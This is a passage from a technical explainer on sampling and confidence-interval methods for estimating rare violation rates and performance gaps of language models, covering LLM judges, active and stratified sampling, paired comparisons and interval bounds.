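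The factor of two follows from the formula for b. If the judge makes at least as many errors as there are violations, it has at least as many false flags as correct ones. The flagged outputs then contribute at least half as much to the sum of squared errors as they would without the judge, and the missed violations contribute as much as before, so the total can't fall by more than half.

In experiments on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, and MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that judge scores cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when the strongest current models judged much weaker ones. A slightly weaker form of the limit holds for continuous scores. But the theorem assumes that every output is equally likely to be labelled, and a team can also use a judge's scores to focus labelling on certain outputs.

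### Labelling where the judge is likely to err

Zrnic and Candès's *Active statistical inference* uses the difference estimator with unequal labelling rates. The best rate for an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. This is the square-root rule with the judge's errors in place of violations.

The poorer judge is wrong about 69% of the outputs it flags and 0.12% of the others. With 2,000 labels, the labelling rates are about 36% for flagged outputs and 1.5% for the others, and the standard error falls from 233 violations to 96. The next table also shows results when the judge's verdicts are used to choose which outputs to label but not to calculate the estimate. Each figure in the second row uses the labelling rates that are best for its estimator.

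| Labelling rates | No correction | Full correction (b = 1) | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every output | 167 | 233 | 145 |
| Best rates for flagged and unflagged outputs | 90 | 96 | 88 |

Once the flags have guided the sampling, correcting the estimate barely reduces its variance further. Most of the remaining variance comes from the 114 missed violations, and the correction can't reduce that part because the judge's verdict on each of them is 0. Without the correction, these 2,000 labels give the same precision as about 6,600 uniformly sampled ones. The judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 3.3 when it guides the sampling, compared with 1.3 when it only corrects the estimate.

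These figures assume that the team knows how often the judge errs. For numerical labels, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the size of the error, preferably on data that wasn't used to train the predictor. For yes-or-no labels, they base the labelling rates on 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a "yes". If p is accurate, this is proportional to the chance of an error, whereas their optimal rate is proportional to its square root, so the rates are more uneven than is optimal. They offset this by mixing in a uniform rate, whose share they tune on past data or set to one half.

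They tested the method on a 2020 Pew survey about the US presidential candidates' messaging, 2019 California census data, and predicted protein structures. For a range of budgets, they drew 1,000 samples and compared how many labels each method needed for 90% confidence intervals of the same width.

| Target | Labels saved against human labels alone | Labels saved against uniform sampling with the same predictions |
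|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation of income to age | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relation between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

The last column shows only the savings from choosing which items to label. The larger savings in the middle column also depend on good predictions. For the survey and the census, the predictor was trained on half of the data, and those labels did not count towards the budget.

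Active sampling could do worse than uniform sampling when the survey predictor was trained on only ten responses. When the predictor was retrained after every 100 new labels, active sampling needed about 30% fewer labels than uniform sampling for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. As with LURE, letting earlier labels influence later choices of what to label doesn't bias the estimate.

### Moving back towards uniform sampling

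Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address the case where the error estimates are poor. Their method considers a range of designs between the active rates (ρ = 0) and a uniform rate (ρ = 1), where ρ now measures the position between the two rather than a correlation. They recommend a geometric path, with rates proportional to

(active rate)^(1−ρ) × (uniform rate)^ρ

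Halfway along the path between the active and uniform rates, an output with an active rate of 0.02% and a uniform rate of 2% has a labelling rate of about 0.2%, before rescaling to the budget. An ordinary average would give about 1%.

The method picks the ρ with the lowest estimated variance. This doesn't help if the active rates are already proportional to the estimated errors, because those rates look optimal by the same estimates. Li and colleagues therefore allow the estimated squared errors to be wrong by up to a total amount c, and choose the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance. A larger c moves the design closer to uniform. They set c by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the error model on part of the labels and testing it on the rest.

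They proved that, as the number of data points grows, the variance is no higher than under active or uniform sampling, provided the chosen ρ approaches the best one. This asymptotic guarantee does not cover a particular sample of a few hundred labels. Li and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen limit on the errors can leave the rates too close to uniform or too far from it.

Li and colleagues also tested smaller samples. They repeated the survey and census tests over a range of budgets, with 500 draws for each setting, and this time counted the labels used to fit the error model. When those labels were few, ordinary active sampling in the survey was much noisier than uniform sampling. The robust version was never worse than either, and it outperformed both on the census data.

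They then estimated the share of right-leaning news articles, the effect of hedging on the politeness of requests, and the share of headlines with misinformation. GPT-4o provided the predictions and a confidence score for each. Using these scores to choose which texts to label often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and some texts had a tiny chance of being labelled. The robust version was essentially never worse than the alternatives and sometimes much better.

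### A comparison with stratified sampling

Both studies compare active sampling with uniform sampling, but a team with scores for every output could also draw an ordinary stratified sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) compared active sampling with stratified sampling on four sets of outputs with complete human labels.

| Pool | Items | Human label | Score |
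|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 pairs of answers | Share of votes for one answer | Mistral and Qwen judges |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 contests between chatbots | Win, tie or loss for a GPT-4 model | The same judges |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 pairs of answers | Preference for one answer | The same judges |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 questions for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS, an automatic checker |

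The three preference datasets gave eight combinations of target and judge, and AttributedQA gave 19 more. The main budget was a quarter of each pool, or 250 labels per AttributedQA system.

The reference method is a stratified sample with ten score bins and proportional allocation. If a pool has natural groups, such as task types, each group gets its own ten bins. The scores affect only which items people label.

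These bins already captured most of the scores' benefit. Sampling without them gave 1.07 to 1.62 times the mean squared error of stratified sampling for the preference targets, and 2.96 times for one AttributedQA system. Adding the best possible fixed linear correction to the stratified estimate reduced the error by only 1.00–5.27%, even though Liu and colleagues used all the human labels to find its coefficients. Corrections fitted to the sample reduced the error less, and some slightly increased it.

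The correction made little difference because the items in a bin have similar scores. If they all had the same score, the sample's average score would always equal the bin's and the correction would be zero. With a single bin per group, a fitted linear correction reduced the error by 5–38% for the preference targets.

A judge that adds information beyond the score used to form the bands could still help. In our example pool, if the poorer judge makes errors at the same rates in all three bands, adding it to the Neyman design with the best coefficient in each band would lower the standard error from 100 violations to about 88.

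**Unequal allocation.** Liu and colleagues also tried an approximate Neyman allocation, using the scores to predict how much the labels vary in each bin. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The system with the largest reduction had five bins in which every human label was the same, so labels there were wasted. For the system with the largest increase, the checker predicted that almost all answers in the top bin would be accepted, so the method cut that bin from 25 labels to five, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. Making the predicted probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of the 27 comparisons.

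**Pilot labels.** A pilot can reveal such mistakes. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of the budget on a pilot and used the results to allocate the rest. The outcome depended on how they combined the labels from the two rounds. One unbiased method beat the reference for none of the 19 systems and another beat it for only one, whereas averaging all the labels in each bin beat it for 14.

The simple average is biased by up to 1.83 percentage points because the pilot's results affect how many more labels each bin gets, and so how much the pilot labels count in the average. When violations are rare, the pilot may find none in a bin. The bin then looks uniform and gets few further labels, so its estimate stays low. If the pilot finds too many, the bin gets more labels, which reduce the overestimate. The estimate is therefore too low on average.

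With the simple average, allocation by scores alone beat allocation by the pilot for all 19 systems. A half-and-half mixture of the two allocations beat allocation by scores alone for 17 systems, with a median reduction in error of 7.4%, but it helped in only one of the eight preference comparisons.

The mixture's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09–93.54% of the time, compared with 93.75–95.08% for score-only allocation. Bias was only part of the problem, since the intervals from one of the unbiased methods, used with the pilot's allocation, contained the true value only 85–93% of the time. That method's variance estimates were correct on average, but they were typically too low and occasionally very high.

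**Active methods.** Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to a fixed pool. The adapted method beat uniform sampling with the same pilot and predictions for 18 of the 19 systems, as expected from its theory. But it beat the stratified reference for only four of them and for none of the preference targets. It exceeded its budget in about 48% of the AttributedQA runs because it controls only the expected number of labels. A version of ordinary active inference with a hard budget cap beat the stratified reference for seven systems.

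**Choosing the best system.** Score-based allocation gave more accurate estimates for most systems but was less reliable than proportional allocation at identifying the best one. With 250 labels per system, it picked the best of the 19 in 97.21% of runs, compared with 99.07% for proportional allocation. With 100 labels, the figures were 85.79% and 89.90%. Score-based allocation raised the mean squared error for the truly best system by 51%. The mixture of pilot and score-based allocation picked the best system in 99.40% of runs, although it was slightly worse than proportional allocation at identifying the top three.

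Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling in score bins and adding corrections or pilots only if earlier data show they help. That seems sensible when good and bad outputs are both common, as in these pools. When violations are rare and the differences between bands are well known, Neyman allocation can do much better, as it did in the example pool.

### Planning the number of human labels

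*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a way to set the label budget in advance. Let n\* be the number of human labels the team would need without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and R² an estimate of the squared correlation between human labels and the values predicted from the judge. Solving the paper's variance formula for the number of human labels, n, gives

n = n\* × (1 − R²) × N/(N − n\* R²)

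If 200 human labels would be enough without a judge and R² is 0.7, scoring 2,000 outputs with the judge reduces the number of labels needed to 65. Scoring more outputs can't reduce it below 200 × 0.3 = 60, and helps little when the judge is poor. If 100 labels would be enough without a judge, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 lowers the number needed from 33 to 25 when R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when R² is 0.1.

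In the example pool, keeping the relative error within 20% took about 17,500 labels under uniform sampling. By this formula, the better judge reduces that to about 8,600 and the poorer one to about 13,800. Neyman allocation would need only about 6,600 labels and no judge, if the team knew the violation rate in each band.

The paper also allows different labelling rates in two groups. With 500 outputs in each, R² of 0.8 and 0.3, and a target of 200, the design with the fewest labels takes 33 from one group and 61 from the other. Using two rates instead of one saves at most 12.9% of labels in the paper's examples, and barely 2% when the R² values are 0.6 and 0.3. But the calculation assumes that labels vary equally in both groups, and so omits the main source of savings when violation rates differ.

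The plan depends on an accurate estimate of R². If the team with 65 labels had assumed 0.7 and the true value was 0.5, its estimate would be as precise as one from 126 human labels instead of 200. The paper advises using a deliberately low value of R² or trying a plausible range. When violations are rare, a small uniform pilot is as unreliable for estimating R² as it is for Neyman allocation. Past labels, or a pilot that samples flagged outputs more often, would give the team more information about R².

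## How is the loss gap between two models estimated?

Suppose a team is deciding whether to replace its current model with a new one. Both models have answered the same 100,000 questions, and a reviewer can mark any answer as right (a loss of 0) or wrong (a loss of 1). The current model is wrong on 12% of the questions and the new one on 10%, so the loss gap is 2 percentage points. Both models are wrong on 9% of the questions, the current model alone on another 3%, and the new model alone on another 1%.

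For question i, let dᵢ be the current model's loss minus the new model's. It is 1 for 3,000 questions, −1 for 1,000 and 0 for the other 96,000, and its average over the pool is the loss gap. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies with dᵢ in place of the label yᵢ, so with independent coin flips the variance is

variance = (1/N²) × Σ dᵢ² (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

The models' individual losses don't appear in this formula. A question that both models get wrong adds nothing to the variance, just like one that both get right.

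The saving is large if the models tend to fail on the same questions. The table compares labelling the same 1,000 questions for both models with labelling a separate random sample of 1,000 questions for each model.

| | Same 1,000 questions | Separate samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before dividing by 1,000 | 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396 | 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1956 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.63 points | 1.40 points |
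| 95% range around a gap of 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | −0.7 to 4.7 |

Both designs take 2,000 verdicts, but only the paired one usually shows which model is better. Separate samples would need almost 5,000 questions per model to do as well. If each label is the correct answer to a question, a program can mark both models against it, so the paired design also needs only half as many labels for the same number of verdicts.

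If the models also shared errors on another 40% of the questions, their error rates would be 52% and 50%. The paired standard error would still be 0.63 points, while the standard error from separate samples would be 2.2 points.

### Labelling only the disagreements

When two models give the same output to a question, they have the same loss, so dᵢ is 0 whatever a reviewer would decide. The team can give such questions an inclusion probability of zero without biasing the estimated gap. Two reviewers may judge the same text differently, so this works only if identical outputs to the same question share one verdict.

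Suppose the 100,000 questions have yes-or-no answers. The models then disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens on 4,000 questions. A uniform sample of 1,000 contains about 40 of these disagreements, and only those 40 need a label. Labelling 1,000 of the 4,000 disagreements instead would reduce the standard error from 0.63 points to 0.095. Labelling about 30 of them would match the original 0.63 points. This is slightly fewer than 40 because the team knows how many disagreements the pool contains, whereas the number in a uniform sample varies.

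The team can't estimate either model's error rate from these labels alone. It would learn that the gap is about 2 points, but not whether the error rates are 12% and 10% or 52% and 50%. To estimate the error rates as well, it has to label some of the questions on which the models agree.

Language models rarely write two long answers in the same words, and answers that differ by one digit can differ in correctness. The team therefore has to predict where the losses differ for free text. The labelling rate should be proportional to the square root of the probability that exactly one model is wrong, by the square-root rule.

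For example, suppose an automatic comparison finds 10,000 questions where the two models' answers clearly differ and 90,000 where they are similar. Exactly one model is wrong on 3,500 of the first group and 500 of the second. With 1,000 questions to label, the best labelling rates are about 4.7% for the first group and 0.6% for the second, and the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.39 percentage points. A uniform sample would need about 2,500 questions for the same precision. If the team skipped the similar answers, the estimated gap could be wrong by up to 0.5 points on average, a quarter of the true gap.

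### Active comparison

In 2012, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, worked out which items to label when the goal is to decide between two models. They chose the sampling probabilities that give a statistical test the best chance of detecting a real difference, and showed that in large samples these are the ones that minimise the variance of the estimated gap. If Δ is the true gap, the chance of drawing item i should be proportional to

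√(expected value of (dᵢ − Δ)²)

The Δ appears because their estimator, like Hájek's, divides by the sum of the weights. An item on which the models agree has dᵢ = 0 but still affects that sum, so it has a small chance of selection, proportional to |Δ|.

In the yes-or-no example, this chance is about a fiftieth of that of a disagreement, but agreements are so common that they would make up a third of the draws. With 1,000 draws, the standard error would be about 0.19 points, compared with 0.11 for drawing only disagreements (with replacement) and dividing by the known pool size. A team with a complete log should therefore use the known size. If it draws only disagreements and divides by the sum of the weights instead, it gets the gap among disagreements, which is 50 points here, and must multiply that by the 4% share of disagreements to get the correct gap of 2 points.

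The ideal probabilities depend on the labels and the gap, which are both unknown. Sawade and colleagues estimated both from the average of the two models' predicted probabilities.

Experiments tested the method on spam filtering, object recognition and two problems with numerical predictions, using pools of 4,109 to 169,612 items and repeating each evaluation 5,000 times. The method needed 70–90% fewer labels than uniform sampling to pick the better of two models with the same reliability. Simpler rules, such as drawing uniformly from the items on which the models disagree, did almost as well. For numerical predictions, so did drawing items in proportion to the distance between the two predictions. These rules don't need predicted probabilities, which is useful because many language models don't provide trustworthy ones.

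Sawade and colleagues also checked for false alarms on the numerical problems by randomly swapping the two models' predictions, which made their true losses equal. The test declared a difference no more often than its stated error rate. The models were small by current standards, and the savings depend mainly on how often two models disagree, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

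### Win rates

Reviewers often compare two answers directly instead of marking each one. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that one model wins, with a tie counting as half. Ties lower the standard error, but few comparisons are ties because reviewers usually prefer one answer even when both are good. With a win rate near 50% and no ties, 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

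*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses judge models to reduce the number of human comparisons. Its *control variates* estimator is the same as the regression estimator from the previous section, so the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the human and judge verdicts.

They measured this share on two datasets of human preferences between chatbots, averaging over the model pairs that had at least 100 human labels. They also tried GPT-4 as the expensive source of labels, with smaller models as the judges.

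| Judge | Human labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Human labels saved, MT-Bench | GPT-4 labels saved, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% | 22.8% | 14.6% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% | – | – |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% | – | – |

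The savings are modest, and even the largest, 24.8%, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on human preferences between models, leaving out every comparison that involved the model under test. A team that evaluates a series of models on the same benchmark could therefore reuse its old labels.

The savings were also predictable. Zhou and colleagues replayed each evaluation 1,000 times at various label budgets, and the reduction in error closely matched the squared correlation. Win rates computed from the judges' verdicts alone were much less accurate, and GPT-4's had a large error that more comparisons would not remove.

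### The gap between a cheap model and an expensive one

A team may also want to know how much worse a cheap model performs than an expensive one. If the team treats the expensive model's answers as the oracle, that model's loss is zero by definition, so the gap is the cheap model's average loss measured against those answers. Each label then requires one call to the expensive model.

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses such a gap to decide which queries need a "thinking" model, which uses more compute because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The other queries go to a model that answers without this reasoning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the loss stays within a chosen tolerance with high probability.

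The cheap model answers every query first, and each answer gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The score is either 1 minus the average probability the model assigned to the words in its answer, or 1 minus the confidence it outputs when prompted, averaged over ten trials. If the score is below a threshold u, the user gets the cheap answer. Otherwise, the query goes to the thinking model. Raising the threshold saves money because more queries keep their cheap answers, but it can never reduce the loss.

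The method estimates the loss from a set of n calibration queries:

1. Draw a query at random, with replacement, m times.
2. After each draw, flip a coin that comes up heads with probability πᵢ. On heads, obtain the thinking model's answer and record the cheap answer's loss divided by πᵢ. On tails, record 0.
3. For a given threshold u, replace the recorded values with 0 for queries whose score is u or higher, since the thinking model would handle those.
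4. Average the m values and add 1.645 times their standard deviation divided by √m. The result is an approximate 95% upper bound on the loss.

The same draws work for every threshold. The experiments used πᵢ = 0.5 for every query and m = 2n. With 300 calibration queries, that means 600 draws, about 300 of which require the thinking model's answer. Some queries are drawn more than once, so by storing the answers the team pays for only about 190 calls.

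Suppose the tolerance is 3%. If five draws from the queries below the threshold are errors, each error counts as 2, so the estimated loss is 10/600 = 1.7%. The upper bound is 2.9%, so the threshold passes. With six errors, the estimate is 2% and the upper bound is 3.3%, so the threshold fails.

The team fixes a list of thresholds in advance, tests them from lowest to highest, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, every query goes to the thinking model. Testing many thresholds this way doesn't require a stricter bound for each one, as it usually would. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time with a valid 95% bound.

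### Results and the missing variance

The next table shows results for two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The comparison rule picks the highest threshold whose average calibration loss is within the tolerance, without adding a margin. Each figure comes from 100 random splits into calibration and test queries, and the scores are based on word probabilities.

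| Benchmark and tolerance | Rule | Average loss | Runs within tolerance | Queries sent to thinking model | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 3% | Upper bound | 2.1% | 89 of 100 | 21% | 38% |
| MATH-500, 3% | Average only | 3.5% | 36 of 100 | 6% | 62% |
| ZebraLogic, 8% | Upper bound | 6.2% | 85 of 100 | 22.5% | 23% |
| ZebraLogic, 8% | Average only | 9.6% | 0 of 100 | 5% | 47% |

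The margin clearly helps, but 89 and 85 successes are fewer than the 95 one might expect. Part of the shortfall may come from the held-out test queries, whose average loss varies by chance. The bound also covers only the random draws from the 300 calibration queries, and doesn't account for those queries being a sample of future traffic. *PAC Reasoning* notes this and makes its guarantee conditional on a bound that covers both sources of variation. Its formulas imply that, with these settings and rare losses, the two sources contribute about equally to the variance, so a nominal 95% bound would hold only about 88% of the time.

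More draws from the same 300 queries would not fix this, since they add no new queries. The paper also gives a version for a fixed pool, where the target is the average loss on the stored queries and only the draws are random. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any sample size but very conservative. With 600 draws at πᵢ = 0.5, the bound can't fall below 11%, so every query would go to the thinking model at a tolerance of 3%.

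Rare losses can make the normal approximation unreliable even when every calibration query has a label. In a simulation with 500 labelled queries and a tolerance of 1%, the normal approximation gave an unsafe threshold in 11.7% of runs, compared with 4.3% for an exact binomial bound.

The savings depend on the queries. With a threshold calibrated on MATH-500, the system sent 98% of problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, to the thinking model. It used 33% more tokens than the thinking model would have used alone, because it also generated answers with the other model. The reported savings also don't account for calibration. An online version of the method collects its labels as queries arrive.

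### Departure from the oracle is not error

A small gap to the expensive model doesn't show that the cheap model is accurate, because the measured loss is zero when both give the same wrong answer. When *PAC Reasoning* measures loss by the difference in meaning between the two answers, it counts a loss even if the cheap model corrects the expensive model's mistake.

For questions with known answers, the paper instead counts a loss only when the cheap model is wrong and the thinking model is right. This requires the correct answers as well as the thinking model's. It also differs from the loss gap, because it gives no credit for the opposite case. Suppose the model with the 12% error rate in the first example is the cheap one and the model with the 10% rate is the expensive one. On yes-or-no questions, the same pair then has three different figures:

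| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference in error rates | 2 points |
| Cheap model wrong and expensive model right | 3% |
| Answers differ | 4% |

None of them reveals the 9% of questions that both models get wrong. To measure the true error rate, a team needs labels from a source that doesn't share the expensive model's mistakes.

### Ranking many models

With more than two models, the simplest approach is to label the same random questions for all of them. Every comparison is then paired, so a sample that happens to contain hard questions affects all the models.

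Sampling separately for each model can lose this advantage. In the first example, if the team chooses answers to label independently for the two models, each at a rate of 1%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points. If it instead draws one random number per question and labels a model's answer when that number is below the model's labelling rate, the two samples coincide and the standard error is 0.63 points. When the models have different rates, the samples still overlap as much as possible. Because the error of the gap depends on this overlap, a better estimate for each model need not give a better ranking, as Liu and colleagues found when they tried to pick the best of 19 question-answering systems.

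Some comparisons can't be paired. Liu and colleagues also estimate how much more often people prefer GPT-4's answers against one family of models than against another. The two averages come from different conversations, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The team can reduce it only by making each average more precise.

Sampling disagreements also becomes less effective as the number of models grows, because a question can be skipped only if all of them give the same answer. Sawade and colleagues suggest averaging the sampling probabilities that are best for each pair of models. They had no proof that this is the best design, but it saved about 70% of the labels in a comparison of 13 object recognisers and 60–85% in comparisons of five models with numerical predictions. They advise against choosing a design to maximise the power of a single test that all the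 models are equal, because one very poor model alone can make such a test significant.

Ranking models also requires many comparisons, each of which could be wrong. With 19 models there are 171 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about nine pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. The model with the lowest estimated loss probably ranks first partly by chance, so its estimate tends to be too low. Estimating the losses of the top few models again on a fresh random sample would correct this bias.

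## How should the uncertainty be stated when violations are rare?

Teams usually report an estimate with a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. This *normal interval*, or Wald interval, should contain the true rate in 95% of draws. An interval's *coverage* is the share of draws in which it actually contains the true rate. When violations are rare, the normal interval's coverage falls below 95% because the estimate and its standard error depend on the same few violations. A draw with too few violations gives both a low estimate and a small standard error.

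Suppose a uniform sample of 2,000 outputs from the example pool contains 6 violations instead of the expected 11.4. The estimate is 0.30% and the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.54%, which excludes the true rate of 0.57%. A sample with 17 violations is about as far off in the other direction, but its interval is wider, from 0.45% to 1.25%, and contains the true rate. Over all possible samples, the interval excludes the true rate about 6.7% of the time, and in nine out of ten of those cases it lies below the true rate.

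The Neyman sample is more precise, but its normal interval has worse coverage, about 89% across all draws. About 28% of Neyman draws contain no violation from the low band. In those draws, the estimate averages 0.48%, the reported standard error is about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.10, and more than a third of the intervals end below the true rate.

### Google's simulations

Liu found the same pattern in a simulated example with 400 runs at each of several sample sizes. With 1,000 labels, the low-risk group yielded fewer than one positive on average. When it yielded none, the estimated standard error was on average 40% too small. With 10,000 labels, the group yielded 6.7 positives on average, but in about a third of the runs it yielded five or fewer, and the estimated standard error was then at least 9% too small.

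A second test used 4,000 runs and five strata that resembled YouTube's data. It compared three kinds of 95% interval:

| Interval | Coverage | Usual direction of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Poor until about 100,000 labels | Too low |
| Jeffreys | Too low in small samples | Too high |
| Stratified Wilson | Slightly above 95% | Balanced from about 25,000 labels |

The Jeffreys interval in effect adds half a violation and half a harmless output to the labels in each stratum. This works well for a single proportion, but the added half violation can add a lot to the estimate when the stratum is heavily weighted. With 100 labels from our low band, that half violation would represent about 450 violations.

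Liu's rule of about 100 positives for a relative error of 20% comes from the normal interval. With x equally weighted positives, the relative standard error is about 1/√x, so with 100 positives the interval extends 1.96/√100, or about 20%, on each side. The rule doesn't apply when the weights are unequal. In our pool, the 6,600 Neyman labels that match this precision would include about 240 violations, but only about four from the low band, so the total is a poor guide to whether the normal interval is safe.

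### When the sample contains no violations

If a sample contains no violations, every label is zero, so the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero. Bootstrapping also gives a standard error of zero, because it measures how much the estimate changes across new samples drawn with replacement from the existing labels, and those samples contain only zeros.

*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives a bootstrap for stratified samples that is meant only for a small number of large strata. Even a large stratum adds nothing to the bootstrap's variance if all its labels are zero. Dobi and colleagues bootstrap each day's sample at Pinterest and flag estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted positives, but this check can't detect violations that the sample missed.

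When a sample contains no violations, a sensible upper limit is the highest violation rate at which that result would still be reasonably likely. If the rate is p, the chance of finding none in n labels is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, often called the rule of three.

| Labels, none of them violations | Upper 95% limit | Violations this allows |
|---|---|---|
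| 2,000 from the whole pool | 0.15% | about 150 in 100,000 |
| 1,247 from the low band | 0.24% | about 215 in 90,000 |
| 100 from the low band | 2.95% | about 2,650 in 90,000 |

In the last row, the low band alone could add 2.65 percentage points to the pool's rate, more than four times the true total. The size of the band hardly affects the percentage, but it determines how many violations that percentage represents.

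### Intervals for stratified samples

*Learning to Sample* (2019) recommends the Wilson interval when a property is very rare or very common. This interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error is computed from the candidate rate, not the estimate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the sample has no violations. For 6 violations in 2,000 labels, it runs from 0.14% to 0.65%, which includes the true rate that the normal interval missed.

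The stratified version, which Liu takes from a 2010 paper by Xin Yan and Xiao Gang Su, computes a Wilson interval for each stratum and averages the endpoints, weighted by stratum size. It uses a multiplier smaller than 1.96 within each stratum, because the stratum estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction and averaging full 95% intervals would give too wide a result. Suppose a Neyman sample contains 60 violations in the high band, 11 in the middle band and none in the low band. The normal interval is 0.36% to 0.59%, and the stratified Wilson interval is about 0.37% to 0.77%. The higher upper limit comes mostly from the low band. Liu's simulations support this method, but it is an approximation and doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every pool.

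*Exact limits* do give a guarantee. For each stratum, the team finds the lowest and highest violation rates that are still consistent with the observed count, using the binomial distribution or, for a finite stratum, the hypergeometric. It then adds up the lower limits and the upper limits separately, weighting each by stratum size. Three bands have six limits, so giving each limit an error probability of 5%/6 keeps the total at or below 5%. The interval for the same sample is then about 0.3% to 1.1%. It is wide because it allows for all three bands being near their limits at once, and more strata would make it wider.

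If a team treats the whole sample as one set of weighted values, it does not have to divide the error probability. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that this can give much narrower intervals, but that large weights can undo the advantage.

### Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives an interval for the average of n independent values between 0 and W, whatever their distribution. For 95% confidence, the half-width is

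W × √(log(2/0.05)/(2n))

With 2,000 equally weighted labels, W is 1 and the half-width is 3.0 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.57%. When outputs have unequal chances of being labelled, W is the largest weight relative to a uniform sample. In the design that labels the whole high band, W is 18, which is the relative weight of an output in the low band. If the team used the same chances for 2,000 independent draws, the half-width would be 55 percentage points.

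In one experiment in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (2016), Hoeffding intervals for a weighted estimate extended beyond the known limits on the answer. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, always reports a normal interval beside the Hoeffding one, which can be too wide to be useful. For the 1,000 paired questions in the previous section, where each difference lies between −1 and 1, the Hoeffding half-width would be 8.6 points and the normal half-width 1.2 points.

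Hoeffding's bound is wide because it ignores the variance, which is small when violations are rare. An *empirical Bernstein* bound estimates the variance V from the sample. In a common version by Maurer and Pontil, the 95% half-width is

√(2V × log(4/0.05)/n) + 7W × log(4/0.05)/(3(n − 1))

With 11 violations in 2,000 equally weighted labels, the two terms are about 0.49 and 0.51 percentage points. The second term protects against rare large values that are not in the sample, so the interval has a positive width even when V is zero. But it grows with the largest weight, W, and is 9.2 points at W = 18.

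*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) caps the weights to limit W, then widens the interval to cover whatever the cap removed. This works if the poorly sampled outputs are a small part of the total. In our pool the low band is 90% of the outputs, so removing it would widen the interval to almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

### Betting intervals for a fixed sample

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed narrower intervals with a similar guarantee. Their method tests each candidate average m by placing imaginary bets against it. If the bets make a lot of money, m is probably wrong. For a sample of n values between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

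1. Choose a candidate m and divide one unit of money equally between two accounts. One bets that the true average is above m, and the other that it is below.
2. Choose a bet size λ for each account. It may depend on earlier values, but not on the next one.
3. For the next value X, multiply the "above" account by 1 + λ(X − m) and the "below" account by 1 − λ(X − m), with λ small enough that neither account can go negative.
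4. Continue through the sample. Reject m if either account ends with at least 20 units.
5. Repeat for a fine grid of candidates. The ones that survive form the 95% interval.

If m is the true average, X − m is zero on average, so the expected total stays at one unit however the bets are chosen. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20. The method therefore rejects the true average at most 5% of the time.

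Take the uniform sample with 11 violations and 1,989 harmless outputs, and a fixed bet of 0.5 for the "below" account. At m = 1%, each harmless output multiplies the account by 1.005 and each violation multiplies it by 0.505. The account ends at

0.5 × 1.005¹⁹⁸⁹ × 0.505¹¹ ≈ 5.5 units

so 1% stays in the interval. At m = 1.2%, the account ends at about 41 units, so the method rejects 1.2%. The upper limit is 1.13%. A fixed bet of 1.5 in the "above" account gives a lower limit of 0.21%.

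Poorly chosen bets widen the interval but don't invalidate it. For a fixed sample size, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a bet of √(2 log(2/0.05)/(nσ²)), where σ² is a running estimate of the variance from the earlier values. They cap the bets so that one unlucky value can't reduce an account to zero. They also reject a candidate if an account reaches 20 units at any point in the sample, which keeps the same guarantee and permits repeated looks at the data.

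The next table compares 95% intervals for a uniform sample of 2,000 labels. The betting row uses the two fixed bets from the example.

| Method | 11 violations | No violations |
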